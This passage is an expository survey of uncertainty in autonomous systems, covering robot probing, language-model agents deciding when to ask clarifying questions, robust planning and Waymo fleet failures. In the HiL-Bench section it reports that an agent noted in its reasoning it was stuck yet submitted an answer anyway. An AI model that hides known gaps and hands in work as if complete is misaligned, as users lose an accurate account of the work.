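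The number of possible policies grows much faster than the map, from 10¹⁰⁰ for a 10 × 10 grid to about 10⁵²⁰ for a 20 × 20 grid, where the interval can be up to 20 moves. In Carwehl and colleagues' figures, the number of states rises from 2,977 to 11,276, slightly less than the fourfold increase in cells, although they describe this growth, too, as exponential. Calculating success and cost for one policy takes about 11 times as long on the larger grid.

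They estimate that testing 2,500 policies on the 20 × 20 grid would take 83 minutes. That is acceptable before a launch, but too slow if the current changes and the robot needs a new policy immediately. They suggest using more abstract models, more computing power or a smaller search space. For example, the builder could set the interval by distance to the nearest rock instead of by cell. With ten distance bands and ten possible intervals, there would be only 10¹⁰ policies, but the robot would treat all places at the same distance alike.

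### When the service can be wrong

These tests assume that the localisation service and the server scan are always right, which Carwehl and colleagues acknowledge will usually be impossible in practice. The assumption makes probing look more reliable than it is. If the service returned the right cell on only 90 per cent of calls and the robot replaced its estimate with each reading, the estimate would be right 90 per cent of the time just after a call, however often the robot called the service. To do better, the robot would have to combine each reading with its existing estimate.

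Exact readings also make planning easier. After an exact fix, the robot's belief is a single cell, which determines the movement controller's next moves. Until the next fix, the belief therefore depends only on that cell and the number of moves made since. With 100 cells and at most ten moves between fixes, there are at most 1,000 such beliefs, few enough for an exact planner if the builder can assign a numerical penalty to failure. A noisy fix would leave several possible cells, with probabilities that also depend on earlier readings, so there would be far more possible beliefs.

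*PARLEY+* (Carwehl, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by improving the search for policies. In tests on robot navigation and a service-based system, it reports significantly better results than the original Parley in 88.1 per cent of cases. This figure doesn't compare the new version with fixed intervals or show how large the improvements were. The abstract describes a proof that the method produces valid controllers but doesn't mention noisy probes, so it is unclear whether the new version still relies on exact readings.

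Earlier work does consider noisy sensing. In *Reasoning about sensing uncertainty and its reduction in decision-making for self-adaptation*, Cámara, Peng and colleagues (2018) analysed a system under a denial-of-service attack and compared decisions that accounted for uncertainty in the sensor readings with decisions that ignored it. Accounting for the uncertainty helped whether or not the system could also reduce it. A builder should therefore make the robot allow for errors in its readings even if it can surface to take more.

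*Towards Uncertainty Reduction Tactics for Behavior Adaptation* tests a probe that improves a measurement without making it exact. A robot must move boxes from one table to another, but may pick up only those of a suitable width. Its camera measures widths with some error. If a box appears to be 50 centimetres wide, give or take 5, and the limits are 45 and 55, the box has only about a 70 per cent chance of being suitable. The robot can use extra resources to move closer and measure again more accurately.

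Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp count picking up an unsuitable box and leaving a suitable one as failures, each with a cost of 1. If p is the probability that the box is suitable, the best immediate choice has an expected cost of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This is never more than 0.5, so even a perfect second look is worth at most half the cost of a failure. The table gives their initial results.

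| Cost of moving closer | Average total cost | Saving compared with never moving closer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot never moves closer | 1.98 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.57 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 1.58 | 0.40 |

The results varied a lot between runs. At a cost of 0.25, the standard deviation appears to be 0.88, more than twice the average saving. Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp conclude that a probe is worthwhile only when its cost is low relative to the cost of a failure.

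The total cost rises by about 6 for each unit added to the cost of moving closer. This suggests that the robot moved closer about six times per run regardless of that cost, and that the benefit would disappear at a cost of a little over 0.3 per move. A robot that compared the cost with the expected benefit for each box would move closer less often as the cost rose, and only for the boxes it was least sure about. Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp list estimating that benefit as future work.

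## When a language-model agent should ask or test

A language model is a neural network that generates text. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in that text. Like the underwater robot, the agent often starts without facts it needs. It can probe for them by searching the web, reading files, running tests or asking the person who gave it the job. All of these probes take computing time, and a question also takes up the person's attention.

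### One request, four uncertainties

Suppose a developer types, "Add a button that exports our customers to a spreadsheet, and make sure the tests pass." The table sorts four things the agent can't tell from this request.

| Uncertainty | Kind | Probe | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "customers" include closed accounts? | Epistemic | A question to the user | Ask if a wrong guess would be costly |
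| Does the code base already have an export function? | Epistemic | A search or file read | Search before writing anything |
| Will a flaky test, which passes on 90 per cent of runs, pass next time? | Aleatoric once the agent knows the rate | Reruns reveal only the rate | Read the test to look for a cause |
| Should the button say "Export" or "Download"? | Variety among good answers | None needed | Pick one |

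What the user wants is usually fixed, and the agent can learn it by asking. But some users don't know the answer or haven't decided, so *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which questions users can answer as well as which missing information matters. The code may also give indirect evidence of what the user wants, for example if every existing report leaves out closed accounts.

The flaky test resembles the backup provider, but reading its code might reveal more than rerunning it. If the test fails only when another test is using the same temporary file, the failures look random but have a cause that the agent can remove.

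The button's label is different because no fact is missing. Papers on language models often call variety among valid answers aleatoric. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives the example of a storytelling prompt with many equally valid continuations, and describes the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as too crude for language models. If the user would be equally happy with either label, the agent has no reason to ask.

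Whether the agent should ask about closed accounts depends on how much of the user's time a mistake would take. Suppose the agent gives a 70 per cent probability that the user wants them included, and correcting a wrong export would take the user 20 minutes. If the agent includes them without asking, corrections will take 6 minutes on average, so a question that takes 2 minutes is worthwhile. If a correction took only 5 minutes, the average would be 1.5 minutes, and the agent should go ahead and tell the user what it assumed. Both results depend on the 70 per cent figure, which the agent needs some way to estimate.

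### What running the model again measures

One common approach is to run the model several times on the same request. If seven of the ten resulting programs include closed accounts, the chance that the user wants them is not necessarily 70 per cent.

A language model chooses each piece of text at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far and on the model's weights. Running it again changes only the random draws. Let W be what the user wants and S the set of sampled programs. For a given request and model, S is independent of W, so

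I(W; S | request, model) = 0

A thousand more samples would measure precisely how often the model includes closed accounts, but would add no information about this user. The 70 per cent could still be a reasonable starting estimate if the model learned from many similar requests. The builder can check whether it is only by comparing such figures with what users turned out to want.

A clarifying question is different because its answer depends on W and becomes part of the text the model works from. Similarly, a file's contents depend on the code base, and a test run's output depends on how the program behaves.

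Resampling can still help with reasoning. A method called self-consistency generates several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, which can remove occasional mistakes. It makes better use of the information the model already has.

The spread of the answers is also hard to interpret. Sampled programs may differ because the request is ambiguous, some of them contain bugs, or there are several good ways to write the program. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can know an answer and still give several valid responses. Agreement can mislead too, as it did when the ensemble trained only in the bay agreed about the strait. If all ten programs include closed accounts, the measured uncertainty is zero, but the user may still want those accounts left out.

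### Separating ignorance from legitimate variety

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are simple to separate when researchers already know which answers are valid. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with two valid answers and two wrong ones. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread that remains when the valid answers are treated as a single group, and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread within that group. Suppose a model gives each valid answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.1. The entropy over the group and the two wrong answers is 0.92 bits, and the entropy within the group is 1 bit. The total is 0.92 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.72 bits, because the spread among valid answers counts only in the 80 per cent of cases where the model picks one.

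A working agent has no such list of valid answers. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) instead has the model write, at each step, its reasoning, a proposed action, its confidence in that action, and a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the user's goal is missing. If that score reaches a set threshold, the program replaces the proposed action with a request for clarification. An agent shopping for "a shirt" should give a high score because it doesn't know the size or colour. If it has a full description but finds many similar shirts, the score should be low, even if the agent has little confidence in its choice.

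Matsnev tested this with five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had necessary details removed. The results use F1, which combines precision (the share of clarification requests that were needed) with recall (the share of needed requests that the agent made). On the household tasks, the new method's average F1 was 73 per cent higher than with a single confidence score, and 36 per cent higher than with a method that also kept past confidence scores in the agent's memory. It was best with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four on the household tasks.

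The method needs only one run of the model per step, but both numbers are text that the same model generates. If the model fails to detect a wrong assumption it has made, its output can indicate that nothing is missing. Low confidence in an action can still come from either ignorance or a choice among equally good options.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, check by running code whether a question matters. For the closed accounts, their method would work like this:

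1. The model proposes the question and two plausible answers, "include them" and "leave them out". It drops the question if it is irrelevant or if the request already answers it.
2. The model writes three programs for each answer.
3. All six programs run on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it.
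4. The agent keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

Different variable names do not affect the outputs, and if one of the three programs has a bug, the other two can still form a majority. Before asking each question, the agent also checks whether the user's earlier replies have made it unnecessary.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with four coding models on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. They compared the agents' questions with a list of necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, one of the alternatives, asks questions when programs sampled from the same request behave differently.

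| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides whether to ask | 41.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Second agent reviews that decision | 33.0 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| CONTRA | 45.4 | 38.0 | 41.2 |

Only about one in six of ClarifyGPT's questions was on the list, which shows that disagreement between samples is a poor way to identify missing requirements. But CONTRA's better questions hardly improved the finished code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6 per cent of CONTRA's programs were correct, compared with 64.0 per cent of ClarifyGPT's. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA reached 57.3 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent when the model decided for itself whether to ask. A difference in output also may not matter to the user.

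### Do the two labels suit a conversation?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too limited for agents that talk to people. They first show that researchers' definitions conflict. Suppose a model has concluded that the probability of an event is either 0 or 1, and considers both equally likely. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its highest if measured by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, as mutual information does, but close to zero if measured by how many possibilities remain. A third group of researchers measures epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, so their answer depends on where those data lie.

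Aleatoric and epistemic estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many estimation methods, so inputs that scored high on one generally scored high on the other.

They argue that, given only the text of a conversation so far, the remaining uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible, and so aleatoric. But the agent can ask a follow-up question, which makes the same uncertainty reducible, and so epistemic. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they add that it could count as epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking and as aleatoric from then on, unless the agent later thinks of another question.

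This objection applies to definitions based on whether an uncertainty is reducible. If epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty about a settled fact, then uncertainty about what the developer meant by "customers" stays epistemic even when the agent has no more questions to ask, as it does for the unmapped rock. But even a correct label doesn't determine whether the agent should ask the user, search the code or go ahead. Kirchhof and colleagues want research to address that choice.

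They propose three directions for research:

- Underspecification. The user may leave the task itself unclear or omit necessary details. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. They cite a study that found such ambiguities in 56 per cent of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. More training can't remove this uncertainty, because the missing detail is in the user's head.
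- Interactive learning. Agents need ways to choose follow-up questions that help with the present request, allowing for what the user is likely to know and how many questions people will tolerate.
- Output uncertainties. An agent could explain in words which possibilities remain, why it can't decide between them and what would settle the matter.

Kirchhof and colleagues also see reasons to keep the two terms, because they are widely used and quickly convey what a method is for. The distinction is still useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to label next. They ask researchers who use the terms to define them and to state what each estimate is for. They accept that a number is better than an explanation when another program must act on the result.

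### Asking about facts that do not matter

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about the facts that affect their decisions. Its 43 planning tasks include delivery routes, staff rosters and production schedules. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, while a simulated operator knows the missing facts and can send at most 15 messages. An optimization program calculates how much harm could result from not knowing each fact.

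Many facts that affect the best plan have a "twin", a similar fact that doesn't affect it. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best routes, and vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts, while one that works out what its plan depends on should ask mainly about vehicle 1.

The next table gives the results for each agent's first plan. The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out.

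| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work (%) | Average loss when it had to ask | Average loss when given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could plan fairly well when they had the facts, so most of the loss came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins, a small preference for the facts that mattered. This preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks for which the researchers could prove which plan was best. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

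The simulated operator answers only questions about specific items, so the agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might well answer that question, which would make the job easier. But in 79 sessions with 19 participants, 43 per cent of human replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7 per cent from an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the participants.

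### Acting without asking

GLM-5.3 Flash generated almost no questions, and nearly all its first plans failed. After up to two rejections, its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. A rejected plan is also a kind of probe, but it wastes work if someone has already started to carry out the plan.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking can help on 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could ask a simulated client any number of questions before it started writing code, but none afterwards. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent of the tasks without questions, 49 per cent with questions, and 75 per cent with the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5, 39 and 71 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main test, completed 67 per cent with questions.

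Agents in that test had instructions to clarify important details. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether agents notice for themselves that they need help. They altered 300 software and database tasks so that three to five necessary details in each were missing, vague or contradictory. The agents had a tool for asking a human, simulated by another language model. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the models solved within three attempts.

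| Model and type of task | Solved with full information (%) | Solved when it had to ask (%) | Missing details it asked about (%) | Questions that were relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |

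Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four models tested on both types of task when it had to ask. Newer models may do better, and the test is strict because an agent must resolve every missing detail to pass.

The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing and went ahead on wrong assumptions, whereas Claude often did detect it. In 45 per cent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. In those cases the agent needed a rule that made it act on its uncertainty estimate, and a better estimate alone would not have been enough.

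Agents also have to investigate before they can ask good questions. Claude asked about 61 per cent of the missing details when it could inspect the database, and 11 per cent when it had only the written task. In the export example, the agent might not know that closed accounts exist until it has read the customer table.

Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of missing details it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other kind.

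### Trusting a wrong estimate

An agent deciding whether a probe is worthwhile needs to know how likely it is to be right without one. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, studied this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In one test, the model answered 1,000 factual questions and could search for a relevant text first. Searching multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor that ranged from 0.1 to 0.65, depending on the question. The model was right 22.6 per cent of the time if it never searched and 57.8 per cent if it always did. For a question with these average chances, searching is worthwhile only if the factor is above 0.226/0.578, or about 0.39.

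The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to correct these estimates, which reduced the gap to 3 points, and then gave the model the corrected figures.

| Method | Questions on which it searched (%) | Correct (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 22.6 | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100 | 57.8 | 0.213 |
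| Model decides | 61.4 | 50.1 | 0.283 |
| Model decides with corrected confidence | 65.3 | 51.2 | 0.293 |

The correction raised the reward only slightly, but it made a much larger difference in a simple game where the model had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could pay to check a box first. The model followed the best strategy in 23 per cent of games when it had to guess the probabilities and in 94 per cent when the researchers supplied them. It could weigh costs against benefits, but it needed to be given the probabilities.

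In a third experiment, the model had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could run small tests to find the format, or write the full program and see whether it worked. After ordinary training by trial and error, it always ran a test first, even when running the full program carried a smaller penalty. When it also received estimates of the likely format, it adjusted its approach to the penalties, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

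In earlier methods, the model asked a question whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold. Ren and others applied this approach in 2023 to robots that ask for help. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with the value-of-information calculation described above for the robot's GPS fix. The language model itself supplies the probabilities of the user's possible intentions and answers.

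One of their tests used guessing games in which the agent had to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases. Identifying the disease correctly earned ten times the reward of identifying the animal. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tried a range of settings for each alternative and report the best one at each price.

| Price per question | Reward with the value-of-information rule | Reward with the best alternative | Best alternative |
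|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | No questions |

Without any tuning, the rule did best at the three lower penalties for asking, but it lost at the two higher ones. A rule with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. Unless the agent was unlucky, the result was −0.96 because it overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

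The penalty for asking a question is hard to set because nobody knows exactly how much an interruption burdens a user. *LHAW* (2026) varied it indirectly by changing how the instructions described the user. When the user was an executive whose time was expensive, the agent did worse on the tasks but gained more from each question. A builder can estimate the burden of a wrong guess more directly, by recording how long users spend correcting work that the agent did without asking. The builder could also use these records to check how often the agent was right when it stated 70 per cent confidence.

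## Choosing actions under the uncertainty that remains

When no probe can help, or none is worthwhile, the system has to act on the belief it already has. It can keep a safety margin, choose an action whose result depends less on the unknown, slow down, rely on spares, or hand the decision to a person. Its builder can also fit a better instrument before the next mission.

### How much room the robot needs

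Suppose the rocks are all on one side of the robot's track. The robot's GPS readings share errors that averaging can't remove, and these leave its position with a standard deviation of 2.7 metres. If the error is normally distributed, it exceeds 3.09 standard deviations towards the rocks once in a thousand times. To keep the risk to one in a thousand, the track has to pass 3.09 × 2.7 = 8.3 metres from the rocks.

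This margin is right only for that standard deviation. If drift adds 1 m² per step, the standard deviation after 100 steps is 10.4 metres, and a robot that kept the 8.3-metre margin would have a 21 per cent chance of reaching the rocks. PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes a similar concern in work that aims to base safety margins for ageing nuclear reactors on probabilities instead of fixed allowances.

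The margin also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose one position fix in 100 is bad, and the errors in bad fixes have a standard deviation of 10 metres. With a margin of 8.3 metres, the risk is then about three in a thousand, and two-thirds of it comes from the bad fixes.

If the gap leaves only 6 metres, the risk with normal errors is 1.3 per cent, which is 13 times the limit. More readings from the same receiver will not help, so the route or the instrument has to change. The detour is less sensitive to position error because it costs 10 units whether or not the robot is on course.

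A better receiver would have to bring the standard deviation below 1.94 metres. Halving the error would do this but leave room for less than two steps of drift, so the robot would have to surface almost beside the rocks. Sonar may be a better purchase because it measures the distance to the rocks directly. If sonar let the robot take the direct route for 3 units instead of the detour for 10, a 700-unit sonar set would pay for itself after 100 missions past these rocks, but for a single mission the detour is much cheaper.

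Slowing down helps only if the robot can detect a rock in time to stop. Suppose its sonar detects rocks 10 metres ahead, the robot takes 2 seconds to react, and it brakes at 0.25 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second it needs 12 metres to stop, which is beyond the sonar's range, but at 1 metre per second it needs only 4 metres. Without sonar, slowing down makes things worse because the current has longer to push the robot off course. If a stretch that takes 10 steps at full speed takes 20 at half speed, the standard deviation of the robot's position at the end rises from 4.2 metres to 5.2.

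### Known chances and unknown chances

These margins treat the standard deviation as known. Li and colleagues show what changes when it isn't, using a structure that fails if the load exceeds its strength. Strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normal and independent, strength minus load has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²) = 10.8, which gives a failure probability of 0.27 per cent. If engineers are unsure of the means and standard deviations, they get a range of failure probabilities, or a distribution over them, instead of a single value.

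The same choice arises for the robot. Suppose the builder suspects that the standard deviation of the robot's position could be between 2.2 and 3.2 metres.

| What the builder assumes about the standard deviation | Clearance for a risk of one in a thousand (m) |
|---|---|
| Exactly 2.7 m | 8.3 |
| 2.2 m or 3.2 m, equally likely | 9.2 |
| Anywhere from 2.2 to 3.2 m, with no probabilities | 9.9 |

The second row averages the risk over two possible models. Using the average standard deviation instead would be a mistake, because the risk rises steeply as the standard deviation grows. At 8.3 metres, the average risk is 2.3 in a thousand, more than double the limit. The third row gives a margin large enough for every value in the range.

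Li and colleagues recommend ranges when data are scarce. A range doesn't show which values inside it are more plausible, and it has no built-in rule for using new data. Bayes' rule can update a distribution over models, but someone has to supply the starting probabilities. According to *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, the Bayesian school holds that a single probability distribution can represent uncertainty from either source. Badings and colleagues disagree for cases like their car of uncertain mass. They see no logical justification for assigning probabilities if nobody has information about which masses are more likely. In the table, assuming that the two standard deviations are equally likely reduces the clearance by 0.7 metres. A builder who can't defend that assumption should keep the extra 0.7 metres.

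### A decision with a probability known only as a range

A Markov decision process is a planning model like the POMDP described earlier, except that the system knows its current state. A robust version gives each possible next state a set of probabilities, so it can also represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the action is entering a narrow channel, the first state is clear water and the second is the shallows. Reaching clear water costs 2 units, ending up in the shallows costs 25, and the detour again costs 10. (The setting and the costs are invented.)

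The two probabilities must add up to 1. The chance of the shallows is at most 0.4, so the chance of clear water is at least 0.6, even though its own range starts at 0.5. Without this constraint, a planner would overestimate the channel's worst-case cost as 13.5.

| Chance of clear water | Expected cost of channel | Cost of detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (worst case) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 25 = 11.2 | 10 | Detour |
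| 0.7 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 25 = 8.9 | 10 | Channel |
| 0.8 (best case) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 25 = 6.6 | 10 | Channel |

A worst-case planner finds the highest expected cost of each action and takes the action for which this is lowest:

best action = the a that minimizes max_P E_P[C | a]

Here P is any set of probabilities within the ranges. The worst-case costs are 11.2 for the channel and 10 for the detour, so the planner takes the detour. It would switch to the channel if trials showed that the chance of clear water was at least 0.66.

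With more than two outcomes, the planner needs a way to find the worst-case probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple method. The planner gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability, then hands out the rest, starting with the worst outcome and filling each one to its upper limit before moving to the next. Suppose the channel can also end in a crash that costs 100, and the ranges are 0.01 to 0.05 for a crash, 0.1 to 0.4 for the shallows and 0.5 to 0.8 for clear water. The lowest values add up to 0.61, which leaves 0.39. Of this, 0.04 goes to the crash, 0.30 to the shallows and the last 0.05 to clear water. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, and the expected cost is 16.1. For a whole mission, the planner repeats this calculation in every state until the estimated costs stop changing.

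### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Badings and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning can be overly conservative. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on the drone's plan, so planning only for the worst wind may make the drone too cautious. The channel example supports this criticism, because the detour saves 1.2 units if the chance of clear water is 0.6, but wastes 1.1 if it is 0.7 and 3.4 if it is 0.8.

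Some of the excess caution comes from how planners define the set of possible probabilities. To keep the calculation manageable, they often choose the worst case separately for each combination of state and action. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that this can produce overly conservative policies. Suppose the robot travels east along a channel and then back west, and each leg costs 5 units with the current and 15 against it. The current's direction is unknown but steady, so the round trip costs 20 either way. A planner that takes the worst case for each leg separately assumes that the current opposes the robot in both directions. It calculates a cost of 30 and would choose an alternative that costs 25.

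Planners can therefore make the set more realistic and still plan for the worst case within it. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that sets that link the probabilities of different actions in the same state typically lead to better performance, for example when planners estimate the set from data. In a small example from Suilen and colleagues, the guaranteed expected reward is 55 if each action can have its own worst case and 75 if both actions must share one unknown probability.

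Another way to limit the caution is to assume that bad conditions occur only a few times. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" model, which limits how many times the probabilities can depart from their usual values. If a mission has ten legs that take 2 units each normally and 12 in bad conditions, the worst-case total is 120 without a limit and 40 if only two legs can be bad. But the model assumes the planner can tell how many departures have already happened. A robot that sees only where it ends up may not know whether the current was unusual or the robot was unlucky.

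If the unknown stays fixed, a system can also learn from the results of its actions, as the telehealth system did by trying its backup provider first. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other always leads to a bad one, but nobody knows which is which. A rule that ignores past results can do no better in the worst case than choosing at random, which gives an average of 5 good results in 10 attempts. A rule that chooses the first action at random, then repeats it if it worked and switches if it didn't, averages 9.5.

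Abate and colleagues make a more modest change: they break ties between actions that are equally good in the worst case. In their simplest example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is zero and both actions earn nothing, so a worst-case planner ranks them equally. Their method chooses the second action because it is no worse when ξ is zero and better for every other value. This wouldn't change the choice between the channel and the detour, whose worst cases are not tied.

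Badings and colleagues also mention conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of outcomes. If the chance of clear water is 0.7, the channel's average cost is 8.9 over all outcomes but 15.8 over the worst half, so a planner that considered only the worst half would take the detour. A planner can instead cover 99 per cent of the plausible models and ignore the rest, but Badings and colleagues warn that deciding which 1 per cent to ignore can be extremely difficult.

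Ending in the shallows of the channel is only expensive, so a builder with reasonable evidence about the probabilities should use that evidence and plan for the average outcome. Worst-case planning makes more sense if a failure would destroy the robot and the builder has little evidence about which probabilities are plausible.

### A hundred separate risks or one shared flaw

The two kinds of uncertainty can require different actions even when the system has no probe. Suppose a company runs 100 driverless vehicles, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. The table compares three possible reasons for that figure. In the last column, there is a 10 per cent chance that all the vehicles share a flaw, and a flawed vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the rare situation that makes it fail.

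| | Independent failures | Shared flaw that stops every vehicle | Shared flaw with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | Less than one in a million | 1% | 5.5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% | Practically zero |

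If the 100 vehicles fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, so the company should expect failures regularly, but only a few at a time. If failures instead come from a flaw that stops every vehicle, the company will most likely see none, but any failure will take out the whole fleet. In that case, a clean record for one vehicle is strong evidence about all the others.

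Spares work well against independent failures. With 104 vehicles, the company would have at least 100 working ones 99.6 per cent of the time. If the risk is instead a shared flaw that would stop every vehicle, the chance of having 100 working vehicles stays at 99 per cent however many identical spares the company buys. To reduce that risk, it would need some vehicles with different software, or a test that could reveal the flaw before the whole fleet goes out.

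The same applies to spare parts on one vehicle. If the robot has two thrusters that fail independently, each on 1 per cent of missions, both fail on 0.01 per cent. If instead a tenth of each thruster's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad battery, both fail on about 0.11 per cent. The second thruster is still worth having, but an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of losing both by a factor of 11.

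Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has had flaws of this kind. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software reportedly could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. According to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), the US road safety regulator found the flaw in every recalled vehicle, although officials described only several incidents, in San Francisco and Phoenix. This resembles the last column of the table because all the vehicles shared the flaw, but only those that came to a closed road could show it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

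### When every vehicle asks for help at once

Handing control to a person also relies on vehicles needing help independently of one another, because people can help only so many at a time. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and each needs a person's help 0.5 per cent of the time. If the requests are independent, about five vehicles need help at any moment, and 12 operators are enough 99.8 per cent of the time. If a power cut makes half the fleet ask at once, the 12 operators face 500 requests.

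Waymo's vehicles treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes the company as saying that a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed its responses and added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Stopping to ask for help is a sensible rule for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's streets. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, describes robotaxis that blocked one another and warns that such a jam may be difficult to clear if remote operators treat each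 vehicle separately.

Waymo eventually told its vehicles to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo later began updating the whole fleet to give the vehicles more information about regional power cuts. A vehicle with information about a citywide outage can treat the next dark signal as part of that outage, so it should need to send fewer queries about individual signals.
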